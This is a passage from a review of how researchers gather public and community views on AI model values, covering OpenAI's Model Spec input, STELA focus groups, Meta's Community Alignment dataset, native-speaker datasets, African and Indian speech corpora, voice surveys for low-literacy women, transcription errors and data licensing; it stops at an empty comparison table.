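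Some of the participants' proposals would clarify ambiguous wording in the Model Spec without changing its intent, and others would change a principle. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set the rest aside on principle or as impractical. Its staff decided in an internal review that also considered safety policy and products already in development.

There is a reasonable case for such a review, because participants judged each prompt separately, and a rule that seems harmless in one conversation may be dangerous across millions. OpenAI mentions that permissive rules could help somebody manipulate people on a mass scale. It also notes that participants gave their views on erotica without having to weigh children's safety or the danger of emotional dependence. A Deliberative Poll would have put those considerations to the participants and shown the company whether they changed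 their minds.

OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, so a participant whose explanation the company had misread had no chance to object. Asking is feasible, since the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders who used Remesh could vote on their final statements.

The participants lived in 19 countries, including Kenya, India, Mexico and South Africa, and were originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's people. The other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each. Participants had to read English, although they could write their explanations in their native language. A Kenyan who reads English can tell OpenAI things that are rare in its training data, but the survey excluded anyone who cannot read and most people who read only Swahili or Hindi. OpenAI lists the language requirement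 among the sources of selection bias.

### Small groups instead of a large vote

Researchers at Google DeepMind chose their participants because AI developers tend to overlook them. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023 with 44 people from four American groups: 12 women, 9 Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Each community had its own two sessions, so participants could talk about insults aimed at people like themselves without first having to explain those insults to everyone else.

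The discussions centred on examples of chatbots behaving badly. For each community, the researchers hired four experts, including journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers, to list the kinds of hateful or demeaning language its members encounter. A language model then generated hundreds of imaginary conversations on each theme, such as a chatbot hinting that Latino people may be in the country illegally. The researchers picked six to ten conversations for each session. They left out the most offensive ones, partly to spare participants, and the obviously harmless ones, because they wanted borderline cases that people would argue about.

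Before the session, participants read an introduction to chatbots, rated each conversation on a seven-point scale, and gave their reasons. They then discussed the conversations for 90 minutes with a professional moderator. The researchers turned what they heard into a set of rules, which experts on each community reviewed. Each of the 44 participants received $150, for a total of $6,600.

With four to six people in a session, each had perhaps 15 to 20 minutes to speak, and could convey far more than a Polis participant could by clicking "agree" 40 times. The moderator could also ask what somebody meant. Because the sessions included introductory material, there was no need to screen out people who had never heard of generative AI. But a dozen women cannot represent the women of the United States, and Bergman and colleagues describe the groups they drew participants from as large and multifaceted.

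STELA came closer than the other two exercises to reaching the people developers usually miss, but a group with a history of discrimination is not necessarily missing from the written record. African Americans have a large literature of their own, and American women write as much as anyone. Participants also had to speak fluent English and join a video call. A Southeast Asian refugee who speaks only Hmong or Khmer could not have taken part, though her values might be the hardest to find in writing. Participants answered aloud, so the method could in principle include her if the organisers hired a moderator who spoke her language and read her the preparatory material.

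Bergman and colleagues also warn that participatory research can be extractive, meaning a company uses a community's knowledge to improve products that mainly benefit the company. Paying participants $75 an hour partly addresses this concern but gives them no control over what happens to the rules.

### What survives in the companies' current rules

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respecting disability rights, taken from its research on the American vote. It did not announce adopting any of the other ideas unique to the public's list. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the character and priorities it wants Claude to have, so readers can no longer compare its text line by line with the public's 75 principles.

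OpenAI's current rules are easier to connect to public input, though only in general terms. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it has made many changes because of public feedback. It groups feedback forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to gather democratic input, so readers can't tell from the statement how much the survey contributed. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text, while the public can comment but not vote.

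The structure of the Model Spec also limits what public input can affect. It separates hard rules, which nobody using the model can override, from defaults, which apply until a user or developer asks for something else. For example, a user can ask the model to be rude, but cannot override the rule against helping with a bomb. OpenAI said in its account of the survey that it was less likely to adopt changes at higher levels of this hierarchy. The public therefore has most influence over settings that individual users can often change. Defaults still matter because many people never change them, and people new to chatbots may not know that they can.

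A community could also write rules for a model that no single company controls. After its work with Anthropic, the Collective Intelligence Project spent a year developing a process that lets any group shape an openly available model with its own constitution, as described in *Community Models*. Members of a small language community would then not have to persuade a majority of Americans or a review team in San Francisco. But they would need technical help. Anthropic doubted that its own team could have trained the two models in the 2023 experiment without working closely with the method's inventors.

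## Community Alignment: how the answers on offer limit what can be learned

Participants in OpenAI's survey could rank only the four responses OpenAI showed them. Every preference dataset has this limitation, and it gets worse when a language model writes all the responses, because they may all be versions of the same answer. Researchers at Meta measured the problem and then released a large dataset, Community Alignment, designed to reduce it.

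*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like a response that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about healing taking time. If the model writes only secular responses, both groups have to choose among those. A developer who studied their choices would find no sign that anyone had wanted religious comfort.

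The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between pairs, shows why. Suppose a person gives each response a score of q + w × r. Here q is the response's general quality, r is 1 if it mentions faith and 0 if it doesn't, and w is how much the person wants it to. The probability of choosing response A over response B is then:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = (q_A − q_B) + w × (r_A − r_B)

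If the two responses are equally good and only A mentions faith, a devout person with w = 2 chooses A 88% of the time, and a person with w = −2 chooses it 12% of the time. If both responses are equally good and secular, r_A − r_B is zero for any w, so both people choose each response half the time, and collecting more of these choices would not help us estimate w.

### What 15,000 people chose

The researchers wanted to know whether models' usual answers cover the range of values people hold. They relied on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

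- *Traditional versus secular-rational values.* Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, national pride and deference to authority. Secular-rational values give these less weight and put more on reason and individual choice.
- *Survival versus self-expression values.* Survival values put economic and physical security first, and tend to go with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values stress personal autonomy, tolerance, the environment and having a say in decisions.

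YouGov recruited 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help in talking to one's mother, with four responses to each. One response was the default answer from Llama 3.3, a Meta model. The researchers picked the other three by hand to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a position in between.

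Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0 for a traditional or survival response, 0.5 for the balanced one and 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression one, then averaged each person's scores. People were spread widely around the middle, in much the same way in all five countries, although the two dimensions explain large differences between countries in the World Values Survey. They suspect the countries looked similar because they asked about travel plans and wedding toasts rather than God or abortion.

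The researchers then gave the prompts to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, judge where each answer fell relative to the balanced response. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the corner for secular-rational and self-expression values, compared with only 41% of human preference scores. The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so current models may behave differently.

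To calculate the 41% figure, the researchers took the lowest score any model received on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. Even someone more secular than every model therefore counted as a match.

They also left out every choice of the default Llama answer, because it usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, and participants therefore often had two responses of that kind to choose from and only one of the opposite kind. But participants picked the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, so the exclusion removes most of the American choices and a large difference between countries in how much people liked the default. With the default included, the scores shifted towards self-expression, though many people in every country still favoured survival values.

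This leaves few choices per person. About 14 of the 20 prompts each participant saw concerned these two dimensions. An American who chose the default 61% of the time would have five or six choices left, or about three per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the other three responses would score away from the exact middle about three times in four. So some of the apparent variety among people must be chance, and comparing each person's scores on two halves of the prompts would show how much.

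The models' answers also depended on the language. In French, Italian and Portuguese they varied a little more than in English, and in Hindi some models' answers moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, a small Llama model emphasised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi.

### Do the models really all sound alike?

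Other researchers have disputed how similar models' answers are. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues reported an "Artificial Hivemind", in which different models gave remarkably similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this test was too easy to pass, because it compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Any two metaphors about time will have more in common than a metaphor and a recipe. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

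Their objection applies less to the Meta study, which compared models' answers with the choices people made on the same prompts. They also found that changing the prompt reliably makes a model's answers more varied, and the Meta researchers' remedy depends on this effect.

### Asking for contrasting answers

Developers usually produce candidate responses by asking a model the same question several times. They can also raise the *temperature*, which makes the model's choice of words more random, or use several models. These methods change the wording more than the values. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies from GPT-4o to a user who was procrastinating and wanted to chat, all four began "Of course!" and asked much the same question. On average across models, only 15% of such sets contained a traditional response, and 30% contained a survival response.

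Their alternative is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They use a single prompt to have the model "generate four responses that represent diverse values". Because the model writes all four together, it can make each differ from the others. One of the new replies to the procrastinator suggested starting with just five minutes of work, and another said that life isn't all about productivity.

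With this method, 60% of sets contained a traditional response and 53% contained a survival one, although the prompt mentioned neither. A person who makes 67 choices and always wants a traditional response would have about 40 chances to show that preference, up from about 10. Two sets in five would still contain no traditional response.

### Can a model learn the missing preferences?

To test whether the wider choice matters for training, the researchers used prompts from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 21 language models. They prepared three sets of candidate responses to the same prompts: repeated samples from one Llama model, the original responses from PRISM's 21 models, and contrasting responses from the same Llama model. A judge based on GPT-4o replaced PRISM's participants and chose the response that best expressed a given value, simulating a person who always prefers,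 for example, the traditional answer.

They then tried four ways of teaching this preference to two Llama models. The simplest was to put ten examples of preferred responses in the prompt. The others were supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The table shows how often the smaller model trained with DPO expressed the intended value better than the original model, where 50% means no change.

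| Value to be learned | Repeated samples, one model | PRISM's responses, 21 models | Contrasting responses, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Contrasting responses from one model were much better for learning the preference than ordinary responses from 21 models. They helped even with secular-rational values, which the models already favoured, because a person's choice between two secular answers reveals little about whether they want a secular answer.

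Zhang and colleagues claim improvements for every method and every value, but their full results include an exception. When they put examples in the prompt to teach survival values, the smaller model scored lower with contrasting responses (42.8%) than with PRISM's original ones (49.4%). Gains for secular-rational values were also modest with some methods. The larger model, for example, scored 55.3% after supervised fine-tuning.

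The same judge chose the preferred responses and scored the trained models, so a model could do well by learning the judge's quirks. The researchers point out that this applied to all three sets of responses, so it can't easily explain why one set worked so much better. The experiment shows that a strong, consistent preference is easier to learn when the options differ, but not how well the method works with real people, whose preferences are weaker and more mixed.

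### The dataset Meta released

The Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons, in which 3,603 people in the same five countries chose among four responses. These were different people from the 15,000 in the YouGov survey. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, mistakenly credits the dataset with 15,000 YouGov participants. The mistake matters because only the survey sample was nationally representative.

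Each conversation lasted two to four turns. In the first turn, annotators chose among four responses, three of them contrasting and one a default. In later turns, all four were contrasting. The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts, and annotators wrote the rest and all the follow-up messages. They were told to talk about something that reflected their values, such as work, religion or family.

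About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, which is unusual. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a widely used collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that 76.3% were in English and just one was in Hindi.

At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree. In most preference datasets, only one person judges the responses to each prompt. If that person prefers a religious answer, researchers can't tell whether others would too.

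For 44% of the comparisons, annotators also explained their choice, so the reasons come from the annotators themselves, whereas in PLURAL they come from a language model. But all annotators had to write their explanations in English so that the company managing the work could check their quality. For example, an Italian who chose an Italian response for how it described family would have to explain that choice in a second language.

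People might also choose a response because it flatters them, which would make their choices weak evidence of their values. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) checked this in the English part of the dataset. The chosen response agreed with the user more than a rejected one did in 16.5% of pairs and less in 15.7%, so annotators do not seem to have simply rewarded agreement.

### Who the annotators were

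Meta hired annotators through a data-labelling company, which paid between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education. The first round, in April and May 2025, produced a skewed group of annotators, so the researchers ran a second round that autumn to recruit the people they had missed. They removed more than 350 annotators for poor work. Some had failed attention tests in which only one of the four responses had anything to do with the prompt.

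Community Alignment aimed to match its annotators to each country's users of generative AI, not its whole population. Even this was hard. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. In India, 69% of annotators were men, 74% were under 35 and about 82% had finished a degree or other post-secondary course. Only about two of the 703 Brazilian annotators were Indigenous.

To correct part of the skew, Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They couldn't balance it by education, and they warn against treating it as fully representative. All annotators needed some English to follow the instructions, which made it harder to find people with little schooling outside the United States.

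Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL from existing survey answers because they thought recruiting annotators worldwide was too hard. Meta's experience supports them. It could afford two rounds of recruitment but still ended up with mostly young, educated people in India.

### What contrasting answers still leave out

The main evidence for the method concerns two dimensions that the researchers chose. They concede that this makes the positive result weaker than the negative one. If models can't learn even these broad, well-known differences from ordinary datasets, those datasets have a serious gap. But success on two dimensions doesn't show that the method would bring out others, such as how far a person's duties extend to distant cousins or the dead.

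A language model still writes every option. When Llama writes a traditional answer, it draws on what it has read about traditional people, much of it written by outsiders. A devout villager may choose that answer because it comes closest to her view, even if no one she knows would put it that way. In an earlier pilot on Remesh, the researchers let about 200 people in each country describe a better response when none of the options suited them. Annotators for the released dataset couldn't do this, except by complaining in their explanations.

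Zhang and colleagues argue that models have already learned about a wide range of values but don't express them by default. That is plausible for French Catholics or American evangelicals, who have written a great deal, but less so for people absent from the written record, because prompting a model for variety can't bring out what it never learned.

Community Alignment uses English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, which all have large written literatures, so it avoids the difficulty of collecting answers in languages with little written text. About a quarter of the Indian annotators belonged to the Dravidian group, whose languages include Tamil and Telugu, but they had to work in Hindi or English.

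### Relying on native speakers

Native speakers had more control over the questions in *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), a smaller dataset. It contains 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and 31,700 responses, mostly from nine language models. Nine native speakers (two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese) helped select the questions and rated how well the responses fitted their own culture on a scale from 1 to 10.

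Existing collections had few questions about social norms or everyday habits, so the researchers asked native speakers who had lived abroad to write more. These writers looked for ideas in online posts about culture shock, because people often notice a custom only when they go somewhere that doesn't have it.

The researchers then tested how well the web covers this knowledge. They asked local people whether they knew the answers to a sample of questions, and gave the best of the top ten Google results a score out of 10.

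| Questions about | Chinese: locals who knew | Chinese: web score | Arab: locals who knew | Arab: web score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 96% | 2.69 | 100% | 2.31 |
| Everyday habits | 100% | 2.90 | 90% | 2.96 |
| Language and proverbs | 56% | 6.53 | 20% | 7.19 |

Guo and colleagues suggest that people seldom write down what their neighbours take for granted. For norms and habits, they got better results by searching in English, the language in which foreigners ask about them. So even people who write a lot may leave out part of how they live. Still, some of this knowledge does appear in text, since GPT-4o scored 8.72 on the Chinese norms.

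Training on CARE's ratings improved models' answers by up to 29%. Among models trained with DPO, those using CARE beat those using general preference data in 10 of 12 combinations of model and language. But the ratings helped least where a model had little relevant knowledge. After training, the score of Mistral 7B, a small model, fell from 3.03 to 2.43 on Chinese foods, places and other cultural items. If all of a model's answers lack the needed information, choosing the best one can't supply it, which is a serious problem for any community the written record hardly covers.

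CARE is also stronger on customs than on contested values, because it excluded controversial topics, such as whether fears about the niqab are exaggerated, and kept questions like whether Chinese people enjoy stinky tofu. Leaving those topics out partly explains why annotators agreed so closely. Its two Arab annotators, both at university level, can hardly represent more than 400 million people.

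*Pragyaan* (2025) covers more Indian languages than Community Alignment, with 100,000 preference items in ten of them, including Tamil, Telugu and Bengali. Human annotators refined text that language models had generated, so they could correct the options as well as choose among them.

Recent work on African languages mostly collects other kinds of judgement. *AfriGuard* (2026) provides safe and unsafe prompts in ten languages, including Wolof, Oromo and Hausa, for testing whether models refuse dangerous requests. *AfrIFact* (2026) covers the same ten languages for fact-checking. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tests a method for settings with little preference data. The tests used preferences in seven languages, including German and Japanese, but for African languages they used social media posts labelled as positive, negative or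 neutral.

AfriHate comes closer to recording values. According to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), three or four annotators judged whether each message in 15 African languages was hateful, abusive or neutral, and the data preserve individual labels for 14 of the languages. Researchers can therefore study disagreements in those languages instead of seeing only the majority's verdict. But the labels show only what annotators find offensive, not what they would have liked somebody to say.

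## Spoken data from people who do not write

Annotators for Community Alignment and CARE had to be able to read and write. Filmed briefings and surveys read aloud reach people who can't, but they still reduce most of what people say to a score or a ticked option. A recording can keep a person's own words, including reasons that the survey designers didn't think to list.

In recent years researchers have recorded tens of thousands of hours of speech in languages with little written text. They made most of these recordings so that machines could recognise or produce the language, which does not require speakers to express any opinions. Far fewer projects record people to learn what matters to them. A large archive of speech may therefore contain very little evidence of its speakers' values.

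### Recording languages for machines

One of the largest efforts is African Next Voices. Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria lead it, according to *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a paper on speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages. Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* reported in September 2025 that the project was releasing 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages. Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* puts the Gates Foundation's grant at $2.2 million. A blog post by one of the partners, Way With Words' *African Speech Data Is Reaching a New Level*, gives a total of more than 18,000 hours in 24 languages.

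*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Kenyan team recorded about 3,000 hours of speech in Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. Local organisers, often respected figures in the community, recruited speakers to use a smartphone app. Speakers read sentences aloud for 22% of the hours. For the rest, they picked a question or a picture and talked for up to 90 seconds. Speakers earned about $16 for each hour of speech that passed the checks.

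The team recorded languages that are scarce in writing, but hardly any of these speakers are likely to be people who don't write. Most can probably write in English or Swahili. Of the 4,677 contributors, 64% had tertiary education and only 2.6%, about 120 people, had stopped at primary school. Contributors had to read the project's terms before agreeing to them, and the app often failed on older, cheaper phones.

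Google's WAXAL, named after the Wolof word for "speak", is a similar collection. African universities and companies gathered the recordings between 2021 and 2024. In February 2026, HapaKenya's *Google WAXAL project adds new AI speech dataset for 21 African languages* (2026) reported the release, and Google's *Introducing WAXAL* gave its size as over 11,000 hours. It has since grown to 27 languages and more than 14,100 hours, according to *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026). In 19 of the languages, people described pictures in their own surroundings. The others have only studio recordings for building synthetic voices.

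India's Project Vaani, which the Indian Institute of Science runs with Google, tried harder to include people who can't read. Coordinators travelled to villages and towns, handled registration for the speakers and showed them pictures. The project required at least 800 speakers from each district, all aged 20 to 70 and native to the area, and encouraged them to use the language they speak at home. Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *VAANI* that pictures also work for languages without a script of their own. But the lowest category on the project's education form is "below 10th", which covers both people who never went to school and people who left at 15, so the form doesn't record how many speakers were unable to read.

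| Project | Hours of speech | Languages | Speakers | What speakers responded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Next Voices, Kenya | 3,005 | 5 | 4,677 | Sentences, questions and pictures |
| WAXAL, natural speech | about 14,100 | 19 | over 5,000 | Pictures |
| Vaani | 31,255 | 105 | 158,441 | Pictures |

### Can a picture reveal what somebody values?

A Vaani speaker sees a picture and says whatever comes to mind. A woman shown a photograph of a well could explain which families may draw water from it and whether she thinks that is fair, but the procedure makes this unlikely. The pictures contain no people, to protect privacy, and speakers aim for 10 to 20 seconds on each. Quality checkers must then judge whether the recording is about the image, so they might flag her remarks on fairness as irrelevant.

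The finished clips are short, too. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026), a test set drawn from the project's Hindi recordings, contains 5,050 utterances totalling 10.91 hours, an average of just under eight seconds each. Speakers can name what is in a picture in that time, but they can seldom give a reason.

Pulikodan and colleagues argue that pictures put less pressure on people to give socially acceptable answers than conversation does. They are probably right, but partly because describing a picture of a well doesn't require anyone to take a position.

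Spoken questions offer more evidence of values. The South African branch of African Next Voices recorded 3,000 hours of speech in seven languages. Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) explain in *Swivuriso* that prompt writers learned to ask "What is your favourite fruit, and why?" instead of asking only for the fruit. Asking why could also bring out people's reasons for their views on inheritance or punishment. But the team told speakers to avoid sharing personal content, which is sensible because anyone can download the recordings, though it makes it harder to learn what the speakers care about.

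The improvised stories in the Kenyan collection may be the most promising material. Storytellers usually let listeners know who behaved well and who deserved what happened, much as Russell expects of written stories. The collection has about 102 hours of these stories across its five languages, or 4% of the unscripted speech. However, the people telling them are mainly young and college-educated.

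### Voices of the Poor

The World Bank's *Voices of the Poor* is the best-known large-scale attempt to ask people with little schooling what a good life is. Deepa Narayan led the research, which the Bank published in three volumes between 2000 and 2002. For the first volume, she and her colleagues reanalysed 81 earlier studies of poverty from 50 countries, covering about 40,000 people. For the second, teams did fieldwork with about 20,000 more people in 23 countries in 1999.

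The fieldworkers mostly held group discussions, with some individual interviews. They asked people to describe a good life and a bad one in their own terms, to sort local households by how well they were doing, and to rank their problems. People could do this by talking, drawing on the ground or moving stones and seeds, so nobody had to read.

Participants wanted enough food and income, but they also talked about peace of mind, belonging to a community, bringing up children properly and being able to choose what to do. Many described humiliation by officials and clinic staff, and in many places they saw the police as a danger. A questionnaire about income would have missed most of this.

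The teams chose sites and participants deliberately instead of drawing a probability sample, so the results can't show how common any of these views were. Local teams took notes on what participants said and wrote site reports, national teams summarised those reports, and the global volumes took their quotations from the summaries. Anne Rademacher and Raj Patel, who co-wrote the first volume, later criticised this process for removing statements from the local circumstances that gave them meaning.

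### Automated interviews in rural India

Voice software could survey many more people and ask everyone the questions in the same way. In November and December 2025, 315 married women in four rural districts of Uttar Pradesh and Bihar answered ten questions in one of six ways (Maurya 2026, *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*). Of the women, 38% had no formal schooling and 44% had only primary education.

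The questions began with age and schooling. They went on to whether a woman may leave home alone or spend small sums without permission, and ended with menstruation, contraception and who decides whether she will have another child.

| How women took the survey | Women | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Local volunteer reading from a paper form | 60 | 46% |
| Web form with optional audio | 60 | 51% |
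| Synthetic voice on a web page, answers tapped | 45 | 68% |
| Simple automated phone call | 60 | 74% |
| Phone call with respectful greetings, slower speech and reminders that she could skip questions | 45 | 83% |
| The same, with local forms of address and sounds such as "hmm" | 45 | 89% |

Community health workers helped choose the voices and greetings. The paper form did surprisingly poorly, given that the volunteer read every question aloud and the women could answer aloud. Many women may have been willing to tell a local person their age but not to discuss their marriage or their periods.

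Maurya did not assign the methods at random. Each of the 21 volunteers used one method with 15 women, so only three volunteers used the most successful method. If women helped by the same volunteer behaved somewhat alike, with the same correlation of 0.1 used for Afrobarometer's clusters, the same correction would make those 45 women equivalent to about 19 independent women. The gap between 46% and 89% is too wide to dismiss easily, but one persuasive volunteer could explain the gap between 83% and 89%.

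Older evidence points the other way. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), a test of an AI interviewer on 104 American adults, cites a study from 2000 in which 24% of people abandoned an automated voice survey and 2% abandoned one with a human interviewer. Voice software has improved a lot since then. But Maurya compared voice software with local volunteers, and trained interviewers like those the large value surveys employ might have done much better.

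All ten questions had fixed or very short answers. The answers show what a woman is allowed to do, but give little evidence of what she thinks she should be allowed to do or why. Asking her that would produce a longer answer, which is much harder for software to process.

### What can happen to one spoken answer

A farmer in Madagascar might receive an automated call asking whether her family should sell a field to a company. She might reply that they do not sell it, because their ancestors are buried there.

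Recording software has to detect when a speaker has finished, and if she pauses to think, it may cut her off before she gives the reason for her answer. Human checkers can also discard hesitant speech. Wanzare and colleagues attribute 9.4% of rejected Kenyan recordings to long pauses or slow speech. Rejecting recordings on these grounds is likely to disproportionately exclude old people and people who are choosing their words carefully.

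**Transcription.** Researchers usually measure mistakes by the *word error rate*:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the software replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added and N the number the person actually said. The rate can exceed 100% because a confused program may add more words than the speaker used. Diack and colleagues tested three models on the WAXAL languages before and after training on its recordings:

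| Model | Average WER before training | Average WER after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n (Google) | 98% | 43% |
| Whisper (OpenAI) | 123% | 51% |
| MMS (Meta) | 51%, on the 17 languages it already supported | 42% |

Results vary greatly by language. In Malagasy, the farmer's language, Gemma's error rate after training was 23%, but Whisper's was 106% because it usually got stuck repeating a short word. Results were better for South African languages. After training on South African recordings, a version of Whisper reached an error rate of 15% across all seven languages, and its rate for Setswana fell from 223% to 13%.

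At a 23% error rate, a 12-word reply would contain nearly three errors. Some would be harmless, such as a misspelled word for ancestors. But Malagasy expresses "not" with the short word *tsy*, and a transcript that omitted it would describe her family as selling the field. Software probably recognises such a common word more reliably than most, so the chance of this mistake should be well below 23%. A researcher who saw only the transcript could not detect it.

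The word error rate can also exaggerate the damage, because it counts every difference in spelling. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) tested five transcription systems on Hindi recordings. The raw error rates ran from 83% to 101%, but fell to between 5.5% and 12.7% when a language model disregarded differences that kept the meaning or involved similar-sounding words. Diack and colleagues had an AI judge score how much meaning Gemma's transcripts preserved once the model had been trained, and the average was 0.74 out of 1. Native speakers of Akan and Amharic also scored 99 of the transcripts, and their scores agreed fairly well with the judge's. One low-scoring Akan transcript placed a group of women at a shop counter, when the speaker had described them only as standing.

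Malagasy has two words for "we": *isika*, which includes the listener, and *izahay*, which does not. If the farmer uses *izahay*, she is describing what her own family does. If she uses *isika*, she may mean that nobody should sell such land. An English translation uses "we" for both, so it loses the difference between a family custom and a general moral rule.

To count answers, researchers code them, which means assigning each one to a category. They could code her answer as family, religion or attachment to land, and each choice would support a different conclusion about what people in Madagascar value. If the only categories are "would sell" and "would not sell", the coded data omit what she said about her ancestors.

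Transcription errors affect every later step that relies on the transcript. Dalmia and colleagues built a phone agent that enrols mothers in a health programme in rural Maharashtra, and tested its parts on 960 simulated calls assembled from recordings of five women. GPT-5.5 filled in 99.95% of the form's fields correctly when given perfect transcripts, but between 85% and 90% when given transcripts from three transcription systems. GLM-5.1's accuracy fell by 41 percentage points with one of those systems. The fields hold names, dates and phone numbers, which are much simpler than a person's view about land.

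If a phone number has only nine digits, the phone agent asks for it again, but no such rule would catch a missing "not", because selling the field is also a possible answer. The agent would have to read the answer back in Malagasy and ask the farmer whether it is correct. Researchers can also keep the original audio so that someone who knows the language can check what was said when a result is surprising.

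### Other people in the room

A woman may answer differently if her mother-in-law can hear. On the phone, a closed question gives her some protection, because someone who overhears only "yes" or "no" may not know what she was asked. An open question removes that protection, because she has to state her view aloud. Researchers who want her reasons therefore need to reach her when she is alone, which can be difficult in a small house with a shared phone. In *Voices of the Poor*, most people spoke in groups of neighbours, who might remember a complaint about a local leader long after the researchers had left.

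Spoken data can also underrepresent women. The team that recorded Bambara speakers in Mali for African Next Voices could not balance male and female speakers, which *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) attributes to cultural and security constraints.

Answers can also depend on the interviewer. In *Who's Asking?* (2016), Claire Adida and three colleagues compared Afrobarometer interviews in 14 African countries and found that people answered some questions differently when the interviewer belonged to their own ethnic group. An automated voice has no ethnicity or family in the village, but it has an accent, and people may suspect that the government or a charity is behind it. Someone who hopes for a benefit has a reason to give the answers she thinks the caller wants.

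Maurya's most successful version used respectful kinship terms and phrases like "I understand" to make the call feel familiar. This may have put women at ease or made them more eager to please a friendly voice. The study measured how many questions they answered, so its results don't show which happened. Researchers could check by asking some of the same women again in private, with a trained interviewer of their choice.

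### Who owns the recordings

Speakers rarely own the recordings they make. The African institutions that collected the WAXAL speech data kept full ownership of it, but they agreed to release it under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use it, even commercially, if they credit the source. Once other people have copied the files, the institutions have little control over them, even though they still own the data.

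In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud, and about 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of recordings in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition and declined to make them openly available. It also holds decades of radio interviews with elders, which are far better evidence of Māori values than the recorded phrases.

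Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the data, not its owner, and shares it under what it calls a Kaitiakitanga licence, after the Māori word for guardianship. Anyone who wants to use the recordings must ask, and the use has to benefit Māori. Its leaders argue that a people punished at school for speaking their language should not have to buy it back from foreign technology companies.

The CARE principles, which are unrelated to the CARE dataset of cultural questions, apply similar ideas to Indigenous peoples generally. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published them in 2019. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, the community should gain from the data and have a real say over its use, and those who use it should answer to the community and put its wellbeing first. The alliance wrote them partly in response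 to the FAIR principles, which encourage scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but do not address who benefits.

Marivate and colleagues chose an open licence for the South African recordings because restricted data is hardest to obtain for researchers in poorer countries, including those who would build tools for these languages. An open licence also matters when recordings are used as evidence of values, because outsiders who can't hear the original answers have to trust one team's transcription, translation and coding.

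But the South African team concedes that standard open licences can undermine a community's ownership. The team's ethical use statement restricts voice cloning, but the licence permits use for any purpose, so it is doubtful that the statement can prevent much. Marivate and colleagues point to two newer licences as possible compromises. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License sets different terms for users in Africa and other developing countries than for users elsewhere, who may have to share the benefits. Under the Esethu licence, licensing income funds local jobs and more data.

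The case for community control of recordings is much stronger for personal testimony than for descriptions of wells. A neighbour can recognise a voice even after researchers have removed the name, and a woman who has criticised her husband or a district official can't take the recording back once it is online. However, the people who exercise that control may be the elders or officials she criticised. Researchers could let each speaker decide separately who may hear her voice and who may read an anonymous translation. They would have to explain that choice aloud, in her language, before recording.

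## Who is reached, and at what cost

Almost every step in including people who don't write takes an interviewer's time, such as explaining consent aloud in their own language. Many projects have used cheaper methods that require more of participants. The table compares seven of them, and its last column shows whether participants had to be able to read, know English, have internet access or already know something about AI.

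| Project | Participants | Countries | Languages | Sample | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
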